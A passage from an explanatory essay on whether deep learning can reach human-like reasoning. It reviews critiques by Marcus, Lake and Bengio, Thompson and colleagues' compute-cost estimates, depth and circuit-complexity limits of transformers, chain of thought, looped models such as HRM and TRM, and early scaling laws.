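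Evolution may explain why people need so few examples to learn. Sutskever accepted this explanation for sight and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years old. But people also learn coding and algebra from few examples, and their distant ancestors did neither. To him this suggests that people have a better method of learning, not just a better starting point. The argument is good but not conclusive, because coding and algebra may draw on much older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and following a sequence of steps.

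Bengio and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021. They expected more data and computation to improve existing systems a lot, but listed three faults that scaling alone would not fix: the systems needed too many examples or trials, coped badly when conditions changed, and did well mainly at perception and other quick, intuitive tasks. Systems have since become far better at tasks that require deliberate reasoning, largely through chain of thought and reinforcement learning, so Bengio and colleagues were right that something besides scale was needed and right to look for it within deep learning. Systems still need too many examples, though how many more they need than people do depends on what one counts as human experience.

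The open mathematical problems that models solved in 2026 count against a pessimistic reading of the two students. The solutions were not in the training data, so memorised techniques cannot have been enough. But mathematics also suits the student with 10,000 hours, because a machine can practise it almost without limit. The results therefore show that heavy practice achieves more than the comparison suggests, but not that models learn as much as people from each example. Sutskever said in the interview that he had ideas about a better method but declined to describe them, so they cannot yet be tested.

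### Symbols, causes and built-in structure

Marcus made the most specific claims, so his are the easiest to check. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten weaknesses of deep learning and suggested that the field might be approaching a wall. His underlying complaint was that networks learn correlations between features, while people can also manipulate abstract variables. Anyone told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can say at once whether they have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition.

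The evidence for a different learning system was good at the time. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly up the screen. When researchers added a distracting sentence to a passage of text, the average accuracy of sixteen systems that answered questions about it fell from 75% to 36%. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that the language networks of 2017 failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways.

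Several of these claims have since failed:

- There was no wall in 2018. The most productive years of deep learning were still to come.
- Language models now use a new word correctly after reading a single definition, schmister included. They do so without changing their parameters, so the word is gone in the next conversation unless someone supplies it again.
- Marcus also held that deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause. Computer code and formal proofs consist of such nesting, often many levels deep, and models now write both at great length.

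Other claims by Marcus have held up better. Networks still need far more data than people do. Their answers cannot be fully trusted, and their inner workings remain mostly opaque, although researchers can now trace some of them. Marcus also warned that deep learning assumes a largely stable world, which is still true of any system whose parameters are fixed at release.

In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (2026), Marcus cites Meta, whose latest model had disappointed its chief executive, and xAI, which Elon Musk conceded was not built right the first time. Marcus treats them as two very expensive experiments that failed. They are poor tests of scaling because both companies were behind rivals that had also trained very large neural networks. Their trouble shows that money does not guarantee a good model, but it reveals little about whether large networks can think.

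Lake and colleagues made a more careful case, which has aged better. They argue that infants start out with some intuitive physics and psychology. Their best example of a causal model, one that represents how something comes about, is a program from Lake's earlier work that treats a written character as a sequence of pen strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the program could recognise others and draw new ones about as well as people could. It could do this because a person had built in the idea that characters come from strokes, which is of no use for recognising a cat. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* warned about this trade-off.

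Their other example was Frostbite, an old video game. A person who has learned to play it can also try for the lowest possible score, or beat a friend by just a few points to avoid embarrassing them. A network that had learned only to maximise the score would need retraining for each new aim. This was a fair test of networks at the time. Today people can give a language model a new aim in a sentence, so training on a wide range of text has supplied at least some of the flexibility that Lake and colleagues wanted. They had left room for this, saying only that networks would need to get these ingredients from somewhere.

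### Whether tools and search concede the point

Marcus has for years recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. By a loose definition, such systems now exist. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. People wrote those rules by hand, and the checker doesn't learn. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude later cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

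Marcus can fairly count this proof as support for the claim that a network does better with a symbolic partner. But it comes close to refuting the stronger claim that a network cannot handle abstract symbols reliably. The checker can only accept or reject, so Claude had to write the tens of thousands of lines of formal symbols that passed. Claude used the checker as an external tool, much as a person uses a calculator. The older neurosymbolic proposals put symbols inside the learner, and this proof gives no sign that they have to be there.

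Adding reinforcement learning is a larger concession, and it strengthens Sutton's position. Developers added it because imitation alone did not get them far enough. Anyone who believed that predicting text would suffice was wrong, or has at least stopped acting on that belief. But the broader claim was that general methods would win if they could use enough computing power, and Sutton's essay named search and learning as the two that can. A language model that tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work is a fair example of both.

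These additions do least to answer LeCun's point about world models. A software agent can run its code, read the error message and undo the change, so it has little need to predict the consequences of an action. But a robot holding a glass needs to predict what its movements will do, because it can't undo dropping the glass.

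## The case that training cost will stop progress first

Deep learning could be capable of human-like thinking but never achieve it because nobody can pay for the training. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known argument for this. It grants that a large enough network with enough data could in theory reach any level of performance, but argues that each further cut in errors needs far more computing than the last.

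From 2012 to 2019, the computing used to train the largest deep learning systems grew about tenfold a year. Moving to graphics chips made training about 35 times faster in all, which accounts for only a year and a half of that growth. Most of the rest came from running more machines for longer, which raises the cost almost as fast as the amount of computing. AlexNet, the network that won the main image recognition contest in 2012, trained on two chips for less than a week, while a leading image network of 2020 trained on 2,048 processor cores for 11 days.

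### A floor under the cost

Part of the argument is a short derivation. Statistical theory says that prediction error generally falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Opinion polls obey the same rule: halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Making the error k times smaller therefore takes at least k² times as much data. Thompson and colleagues add that the number of parameters has to grow in step with the data. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, training compute grows as

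k² × k² = k⁴

Halving the error takes four times the data, four times the parameters and 16 times the computing. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times the computing.

Thompson and colleagues considered networks with more parameters than training examples. Language models usually have fewer parameters than examples, and Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The derivation still holds because it needs only a fixed ratio between the two. But it also assumes that examples are drawn at random. A learner with well-chosen examples might get more from each one, so the floor is less certain than the algebra suggests.

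A simulation in the 2020 version shows why flexible learners need so much data and computation. Only ten of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. A model given just those ten reached a certain accuracy after 15 examples, while a model given all 1,000 needed 1,500. Penalising the second model for using many factors cut this to 175 examples, but reduced computation by much less. A fourth model, based on an imperfect expert's advice, used nine of the right factors and one wrong one, and it learned quickly but then stopped improving. Thompson and colleagues compare deep networks to the penalised model. Sutton's bitter lesson favours systems without built-in human knowledge, but such systems need extra data and computation to discover what an expert could have supplied.

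### What the survey measured

To see how steep the real costs were, Thompson and colleagues went through 1,058 papers on five tasks: classifying images, detecting objects in them, answering questions, translating, and picking out names of people and places in text. In 2022 they revised the study and extended the search to 1,527 papers and nine areas, including speech recognition and face detection. Few papers reported how much computation they had used, so they could fit curves for only some of the tasks. For those they fitted a line:

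log(1/error) = α + β × log(computation)

ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, provided the most data. Across 80 models, Thompson and colleagues found a β of about 0.08 in the revised study. At that slope, ten times the computing removes about 17% of the remaining errors, and halving them takes roughly 5,000 times as much computing (95% confidence interval 1,500 to 17,500). The computing required therefore rises with about the 12th power of performance, compared with a theoretical minimum of the fourth power.

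For the other tasks they used a rougher measure, the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. The table gives the powers they found with this measure.

| Task | Power, 2020 version | Power, 2022 version | Computing needed to halve the error (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | about 14 | 10.8 | 1,800 times |
| Question answering | 7.7 | 10.5 | 1,400 times |
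| Object detection | about 50 | 16.0 | 66,000 times |
| Finding names in text | about 50 | 37.2 | 160 billion times |
| English–French translation | about 50 | no reliable estimate | – |

The study's most secure finding is that all of these are well above four. The exact values are much less certain. The figure for finding names is based on only 12 models and has a confidence interval from 20 to 200, and the power for object detection fell by two-thirds between versions of the study. Deep learning did not change that much in two years, so much of the difference must come from the sample and the method of analysis.

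### The price of the last few errors

Thompson and colleagues then extended the lines to error rates that nobody had reached. In 2020 the best ImageNet error was 11.5%. They estimated that reaching 5% would cost $10^11 and reaching 1% would cost $10^20, which is about a million times what the world economy produces in a year. By the 2022 revision the best error was 9%, and the estimates had fallen to $10^9 for 5% and $10^16 for 1%.

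The estimated price of a 1% error rate fell 10,000-fold in two years. Most of the fall comes from the change in the power from 14, which Thompson and colleagues had estimated from 13 models, to 10.8, which they estimated from 104. They also tried a curve on which computing rises exponentially with performance. It fitted the data nearly as well but put the price at $10^75. The two estimates differ by 59 powers of ten, so we can't use either curve to predict what a 1% error rate would cost. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They offered the figures as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

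These targets are also poor measures of human ability. On the question-answering test, people match a reference answer exactly 82.3% of the time, and a program had reached 89.9% by 2020. The revised study's $10^15 is therefore the cost of a 1% error rate that people can't reach either. Translation has a similar problem, because its usual measure, BLEU, scores how far a translation overlaps with one by a human. The study's 2020 version counted any shortfall from a perfect score as error, but a second human translator would also fall short by choosing different words.

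### Gwern's objection and the revision

Within a week of the paper's appearance, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, complained that Thompson and colleagues had ignored controlled experiments and drawn their line through scattered results from unrelated papers. In the controlled experiments, researchers had trained one design of network at many sizes and measured how its error fell. The criticism was fair. The first version of the paper doesn't cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Kaplan and colleagues had published six months earlier. Models from different papers also differ in their data, design and tuning, so a line through them doesn't isolate the effect of computing power.

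The 2022 revision has a new section comparing the study with 13 others, including Kaplan and colleagues'. In it, Thompson and colleagues defend their approach by pointing to two weaknesses of controlled experiments. Such experiments cover only the designs the researchers chose to try, so they miss inventions made elsewhere. They can also mislead when researchers start from a good model and shrink it. If a model became useless when its training was one operation shorter, its performance would seem to rise enormously with computing, but the experiment would have shown only that the model breaks easily.

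One real example is NASNet, a family of image networks for which the computing needed appeared to rise with only about the fifth power of performance. If that trend had continued, a NASNet with as much computing as one of the largest image networks would have had an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than that of the best model of any kind, but no such NASNet appeared.

This is a good reason to distrust curves from shrunken models, but it answers only part of the objection. Some researchers fit a curve to small models and then train a larger one to check it, and the warning doesn't apply to their work. That doesn't settle how well such predictions have held for language models. Gwern acknowledged that the revision recognised the earlier research, but was not impressed by the defence.

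### How the forecast fared

The forecast was fairly accurate on its own tests for the two years that the revision covers. ImageNet error fell from 11.5% to 9%, still far from 5%. The best English–German translation score in the survey rose only from 35.0 to 35.14, and the best English–French score stood at 46.4. Computing varied too little across the translation models to estimate a slope, so the 2020 forecast for translation could not be properly tested.

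Costs also showed an early sign of rising more slowly than the first version implied. The improvement on ImageNet should have taken about 30 times as much computing, based on the first version's power of 14. Yet the fitted cost of matching the best model was about $1 million in both versions. This is only weak evidence, because these costs are rounded to the nearest power of ten.

The study was wrong as a forecast about AI in general because it left out models that generate language, which then received most of the money. Thompson and colleagues excluded them because they wanted tests with exact right and wrong answers. In the revision, they estimated that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet would take 10^26 FLOP, and they called such costs prohibitive. Two years later, Meta used more than a third of that amount to train the largest Llama 3 model. Several companies will spend a billion dollars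 on a system that can write, program and do mathematics, though hardly anyone would spend that much to sort photographs slightly better.

The study also could not measure gains in ability that hardly change an average error, such as learning to solve the case in the detective novel.

### The Stanford panel's version

The argument returned in a milder form in November 2026, in the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100 is a long-running Stanford project that assesses AI's development and its effects on society (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12. The panel's first conclusion, which Smith reproduces, is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits of data and computing. As a result, the frontier is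 moving towards reasoning and inference compute.

Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that new high-quality data is running short and that computing for the most advanced models costs too much. The study's panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It also finds that AI's economic benefits do not yet show up in national statistics or in companies' returns.

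The panel forecasts a change of method, not an end to progress. It calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. Part of the change in method had begun more than a year earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Each earlier GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but OpenAI broke with it.

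Smaller models have not made training cheaper, though. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while training compute has kept rising. The leading laboratories no longer publish their parameter counts, so it is uncertain whether model size has really levelled off. If it has, the extra compute must go into processing more tokens, either from more text or from the model's own attempts in reinforcement learning. Training on more text runs into the shortage of data, and Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining. Longer reasoning also moves some of the cost from training to every later use of the model.

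The claim that frontier computing costs too much is hard to reconcile with how much companies are spending on it. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. AI revenue has grown even faster than investment, but all of these companies except Microsoft now spend more on capital than their operations bring in, so they depend on outside money. The panel may be right that the returns don't justify the cost, but buyers haven't yet reached that conclusion.

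### Physical limits, prices and inventions

The claim that cost will stop progress combines three kinds of limit. Some are mathematical or physical: random examples give diminishing returns, there is only so much human text, and every operation takes energy and time on a chip. These limits are real, but the fourth-power floor is too low to stop progress. If costs followed it from the 2022 starting point of 9% error and $1 million, a 1% error rate would take 9⁴, or 6,561, times as much computing and cost about $6.6 billion, which large technology companies can afford. Nobody knows whether any method can reach the floor, but almost all of the difference between $6.6 billion and $10¹⁶ comes from the inefficiency of the methods in the survey.

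Whether a training cost is prohibitive depends on what the result is worth. Economics limits how fast costs can grow more firmly than it limits the size of any one training run. If the cost of a $1 million run rose tenfold every year, after eight years it would roughly equal the world's annual economic output. Training costs therefore could not keep growing as they did in the 2010s unless computing became much cheaper. Slower growth in spending would delay advances that depend on scale, but it need not end progress.

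The rest of the case is a forecast about future inventions, and this is its weakest part. Thompson and colleagues reviewed the ways of saving computation known in 2022, such as specialised chips and the removal of unneeded connections, and judged that even a combination of them would fall short. Their own regression gives more reason for optimism. With computing held constant, better methods removed about 5% of the remaining ImageNet errors each year. At that rate, the error rate would fall from 9% to 5% in about 12 years. The AI100 panel is also more optimistic, since it expects better algorithms to drive the next phase of progress.

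In 2020 Thompson and colleagues suggested that finding better algorithms might itself require more computing power. Gwern argued against them that the most efficient networks come out of research on very large ones. If both are right, cutting spending on the largest models would also slow the search for cheaper methods.

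## What depth adds to reasoning and what a fixed number of layers cannot do

A network cannot learn a computation it cannot represent, no matter how much it is trained. A deep network can compute in stages what a shallow one has to compute all at once. Mathematicians have proved that, for some functions, a deep network therefore needs far fewer neurons. Similar mathematics reveals a weakness of transformers, which perform a fixed number of sequential steps for each token, however hard the question is.

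### Folding a line many times

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, built the standard example from a function shaped like a tent. As the input z goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1, reaches the top at the midpoint, and comes straight back down to 0. Three rectified linear units (ReLUs) in two layers can compute it:

f(z) = ReLU(2 × ReLU(z) − 4 × ReLU(z − 0.5))

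An input of 0.3 gives 0.6, and an input of 0.8 gives 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

Suppose the output then goes into a second tent. The second tent rises and falls once while the first rises from 0 to 1, and again while the first falls back. The combined function has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each additional tent doubles the number of pieces, so k tents produce 2^k pieces. Twenty tents produce 1,048,576 pieces with only 60 units in 40 layers.

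A network with a single hidden layer would need 1,048,575 units to match those 20 tents exactly, because each unit can add at most one bend to the line. Adding layers instead multiplies the number of straight pieces.

A shallow network can't closely approximate the target either if it has far fewer linear pieces than the target has peaks, because most of its pieces span many peaks and can't follow them. Telgarsky used this idea to prove that, for every k, a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can compute a function that every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units gets wrong by at least 1/64 on average. The comparison is hardly realistic, since for k = 20 it is between networks with 16,008 layers and networks with at most 20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version in which the deep network needs only on the order of k² layers, which is still a wide gap.

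The theorem is about what networks can represent. Telgarsky chose the parameters by hand, so the proof doesn't show whether gradient descent would find those 60 units from examples. The theorem also covers few functions. Telgarsky proved that a network of any given size, however deep, will almost certainly mislabel at least a quarter of a large enough set of randomly labeled points. Depth therefore doesn't replace the capacity needed to memorize random labels. It helps when a function has structure that a network can reuse, and the tents are an extreme case because they all share the same few parameters.

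*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that vision, speech and language have a hierarchical structure, which a shallow network would have to flatten very inefficiently. This is plausible and fits the success of deep networks. But as Bengio conceded, theorems of this kind don't cover these tasks.

### How deep networks became trainable

For decades researchers could describe very deep networks but not train them. Backpropagation multiplies the error by a slope at every layer on the way back. Older networks often used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 0.25. Leaving the weights aside, the product over 20 layers is at most

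0.25^20 ≈ 9 × 10^−13

The first layer therefore gets about a trillionth of the correction that the last one gets, so it hardly learns. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. Larger weights can compensate, but they can easily make the product too large. A factor of 1.5 per layer grows to more than 3,300 over 20 layers.

In 2006 Hinton and colleagues found a way around the difficulty of training deep networks. They trained the layers one at a time from the bottom up, and each layer learned to model the output of the one below without any labels. Corrections had to pass through only one layer at a time, and this gave the network good starting parameters for when they trained all the layers together. Bengio and LeCun's deep network for handwritten digits was trained this way.

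The method soon became unnecessary for recognising images. AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 image contest, was trained without it. AlexNet used rectified linear units, whose slope is 1 whenever their input is positive, and was trained on more than a million labelled photographs. Graphics chips made it practical to train a network this large on that many photographs, though they don't reduce vanishing gradients.

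Even then, adding layers eventually stopped helping. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the images it was trained on. The deeper network could have done at least as well, because 36 of its layers could have passed on their input unchanged. Training failed to find that solution, which Telgarsky's theorem allows because it covers only what a network can represent.

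Kaiming He's team fixed this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer computes F(x), the next layer receives x + F(x), and the slope becomes 1 plus the slope of F. If the slope of F is 0.01 at every layer, the product over 20 layers is 1.01^20, or about 1.22. Without the connections it would be 0.01^20, or 10^−40. The team used residual connections to train a network of 152 layers. In a transformer, they go around both self-attention and the ordinary block of neurons, as shown by the formulas in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). Llama 3's 126 layers would be very hard to train without residual connections.

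### Shuffling five cups

Even a transformer with 126 layers has a fixed depth. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits made of simple gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and checks the count against a threshold. The paper proves that these circuits can do anything a transformer can, provided that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The circuits need more gates for longer inputs, but their depth stays the same.

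The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Roughly, a very large team could solve any of these problems in a fixed number of rounds, with everyone working at once in each round. Adding and multiplying long numbers are two examples. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to transformers with far more precision than any real one has.

A fixed number of layers probably can't compose a list of shuffles of any length. For example, five cups stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a list of instructions such as "swap the first and the third" or "move the last to the front". One person can work through the list one instruction at a time. A team can finish sooner by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, until only one instruction is left. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions, and every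 doubling of the list adds another round. Nobody knows a method whose number of rounds stays the same for lists of any length.

The number five matters because the rearrangements of five cups, unlike those of four, do not break down into simple counters that each cycle through a few values. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealised transformer can track anything built from such counters, however long the list.

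No one has proved that five cups need more rounds for longer lists. Formally, the claim is the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that allows the number of rounds to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most specialists believe it, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, from November 2026, still has to assume it. A proof may come soon. That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic proved several lower bounds, which establish that a task needs at least a certain amount of computation. One of them, on multiplying matrices, was of a kind that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had expected to be almost as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, the field's most famous open problem. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

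### How much the limit matters in practice

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs and to exact solutions. Real models accept inputs of limited length, and a modest number of layers can be enough even for long ones. Merging 64,000 shuffles in pairs takes 16 rounds. If each round needs a few layers, a transformer as deep as Llama 3 has enough, so the theorem can't by itself explain a failure on a list of that length.

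Models do fail on such lists, though. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* introduces a test called StateBench, in which a model reads a series of changes to some variables and has to work out their final values. The changes come in four kinds, which correspond to ordinary lines of computer code:

| Kind of change | Example in code |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 |
| Overwrite it with a new value | x = 2 |
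| Change it using its own old value | x = x + 5 |
| Swap it with another variable | (x, y) = (y, x) |

The researchers trained small models of 275 million parameters each on lists of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Transformers learned to set and overwrite values at the lengths they had trained on but got worse on longer lists, and they never fully learned to track swaps, even on short ones. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a running memory after every token, handled the first three kinds of change perfectly at every length. On swaps, its better version stayed accurate on lists up to about ten times the training length.

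Merging 256 swaps in pairs takes only eight rounds. The transformers therefore probably had trouble with short lists because training did not produce a method that a network of moderate depth could carry out.

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6. All did well at setting and overwriting values, but their accuracy on the other two kinds of change fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An idealised transformer can do repeated addition, as in x = x + 5, at any length, so the circuit limit doesn't explain that failure. People would do no better in their heads, and a model that can run code could solve all four kinds with a very short program. Still, understanding real programs involves the harder kinds of change too. In many samples from a standard test of code understanding, altering a variable at almost any step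 could change the result.

Recurrent networks can take another step for every token, but traditional ones have to process a text in order. Transformers process all the tokens of a training text at once, which helps developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff and speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits. The tradeoff may be less severe, because chips can also do much of Gated DeltaNet's training in parallel, and in theory one version of it can track five cups through a list of any length.

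### Writing the steps down

A transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results. Each token it produces becomes part of its input, so the result of one pass through the layers is available to the next. To track the cups, the model can write down their order after every shuffle. At each step, it then only has to find the latest order and apply one instruction to it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such writing adds. The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

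- About log n steps add very little. That is 10 steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem on which they would help.
- About n steps are enough to track five cups, or any other system with a fixed number of states.
- About n² steps are enough to find out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as feasible for an ordinary computer.

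In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. Like Telgarsky's theorem, it shows that suitable parameters exist but does not address whether training can find them.

Writing out the intermediate orders mainly adds time. Suppose a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, reads 1,000 shuffles at one token each. At 2 operations per parameter per token, reading the list takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. Writing 1,000 intermediate orders, also at one token each, takes the same amount, so the total only doubles. But the model can read the whole list in one pass, while it has to write the orders one after another in 1,000 passes, which takes it through 80,000 layers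 in sequence instead of 80.

Harder problems need far more compute. If a problem takes n² steps for an input of n tokens, a model given 1,000 tokens must write about a million more, which takes about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Merrill and Sabharwal think it is probably impractical to run a large transformer for a number of steps that grows as a high power of n.

Long chains also have to be reliable. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it will finish 1,000 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts. For 10,000 steps, the chance is less than one in 20,000. The theorem doesn't account for errors, but in practice a model has to detect and correct its mistakes.

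A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't do some simple sequential tasks at every input length if it must answer immediately, but in principle it can if it writes out intermediate steps first. The strongest form of the objection to fixed depth therefore doesn't apply to models that use chain of thought. Their remaining limits are largely inference compute and reliability.

### Running the same layers again

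A network can also take more steps without writing any text, by sending its signal through the same layers repeatedly. This could reduce the number of layers it has to store. For example, it could store one copy of Telgarsky's tent function and apply it 20 times, rather than storing 20 copies.

In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues applied the idea in Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. As *LoopCD* (2026) describes it, a signal passes through two ordinary layers, then 32 times through a block of four layers, then through two more. The model stores 8 layers but runs 132 layers' worth of computation (2 + 4 × 32 + 2). Users can raise the number of loops at run time to give harder questions more computation. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a study in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an ordinary one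 of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

If the number of loops is fixed, the depth is fixed too, and the circuit limit still applies. If the number of loops can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the network has enough rounds to combine a list of shuffles in pairs. This would take far fewer passes than writing down the order after each shuffle.

Loops save parameters, and therefore memory, but they don't save computation. In the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, a looped layer counts toward N roughly as many times as it runs. Ouro, another looped language model from 2025, went through the full training process of a modern chatbot. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that Ouro used its parameters two to three times as efficiently as ordinary models. But a network that has to run its layers four times to match one three times its size does more arithmetic than the larger network.

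The most striking claims for loops come from very small networks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), published by the Singapore company Sapient in June 2025, has 27 million parameters. Sapient reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of general reasoning in which the solver works out the rule that links the coloured grids in each pair. HRM alternates between a slow module, meant for planning, and a fast one, meant for details. After each round of alternation, it produces an answer and a score that determines whether it stops or tries to improve the answer.

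ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, analysed HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which the analysts found impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning, so the two modules mattered little. The outer loop, which refines the answer, mattered much more. A single refinement added 13 points compared with none, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

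Most of that benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 loops but run with only one at test time beat a model trained with one loop by more than 15 points. So the loops seem to have helped more by improving the parameters the network learned than by giving it more computation at test time.

ARC Prize also found good reason to doubt that HRM reasons in a general way. HRM trains on the example grids from the puzzles it is later tested on, but not on their answers. When the analysts removed all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code number and can't attempt a puzzle whose number it hasn't trained on. It therefore needs more training before it can try a new puzzle, whereas a person can try one after studying the examples.

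The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published later in 2025, replaced the two modules with a single network. It keeps a current answer and numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. With only 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) points out that it relied on many altered copies of each puzzle and a lot of computation at test time. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) likewise cautions that the recursion's contribution cannot be determined from the score alone.

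Researchers have continued to vary these designs in 2026. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) combines TRM's recursion with Mamba-2, a recurrent alternative to attention. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) adds another level of recursion to HRM, TRM and a newer relative, the Universal Reasoning Model. Each model keeps the same parameter count, so any gain can't come from a larger network.

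Other work aims to replace written reasoning in language models. When a transformer writes a token, only that token passes from its last layer back to its first. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries less than 16 bits. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a method called Coconut, which feeds the network's whole internal state back in instead. The drawback is again a loss of parallelism. A transformer can train on all of an existing written chain of thought at once, but it has to compute a chain of internal states in order. People also need further analysis to understand internal states, whereas they can read a written chain directly.

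### A hundred steps in the brain

The brain has a similar limit on sequential steps. In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond, while a person can recognise an object in a few hundred. At 5 milliseconds a step, half a second allows about 100 sequential steps. Like a deep network, the brain must therefore recognise objects in a modest number of stages, with a great deal of work done in parallel. Llama 3's 126 layers and Huginn's 132 are close to this number, although a neural step and a layer involve very different amounts of computation.

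The brain can also continue processing for longer, because many of its connections lead back to earlier stages and let it reuse the same cells. At the same rate, it can take about 12,000 sequential steps in a minute of thought. A transformer with 80 layers takes that many while writing 150 tokens. If it writes a paragraph before answering, its number of sequential steps is therefore roughly comparable to that of a person who stops to think, rather than one who only glances.

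## Whether more training computation still improves prediction

Chain of thought and loops expand what a network can compute, but the network still has to learn those computations. For most of the past decade, developers tried to make networks learn more by using more computing power for pretraining. They expected this to work because of scaling laws, formulas that give the loss as a function of parameters, data or training compute. Researchers fit these formulas to controlled experiments, in which they train many networks at different sizes. Gwern accused Thompson and colleagues of ignoring these experiments.

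### From Baidu to Chinchilla

In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks to translate, model language, recognise images and transcribe speech, each on steadily larger samples of data. In all four fields the error fell as a power of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data removed the same share of the remaining error. Most of the exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, so that share was between 15% and 55%. Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but hardly changed the exponent.

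In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues studied transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, data and training compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven powers of ten. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. At these sizes, making a network deeper and narrower with the same number of parameters made little difference to the loss within a broad range.

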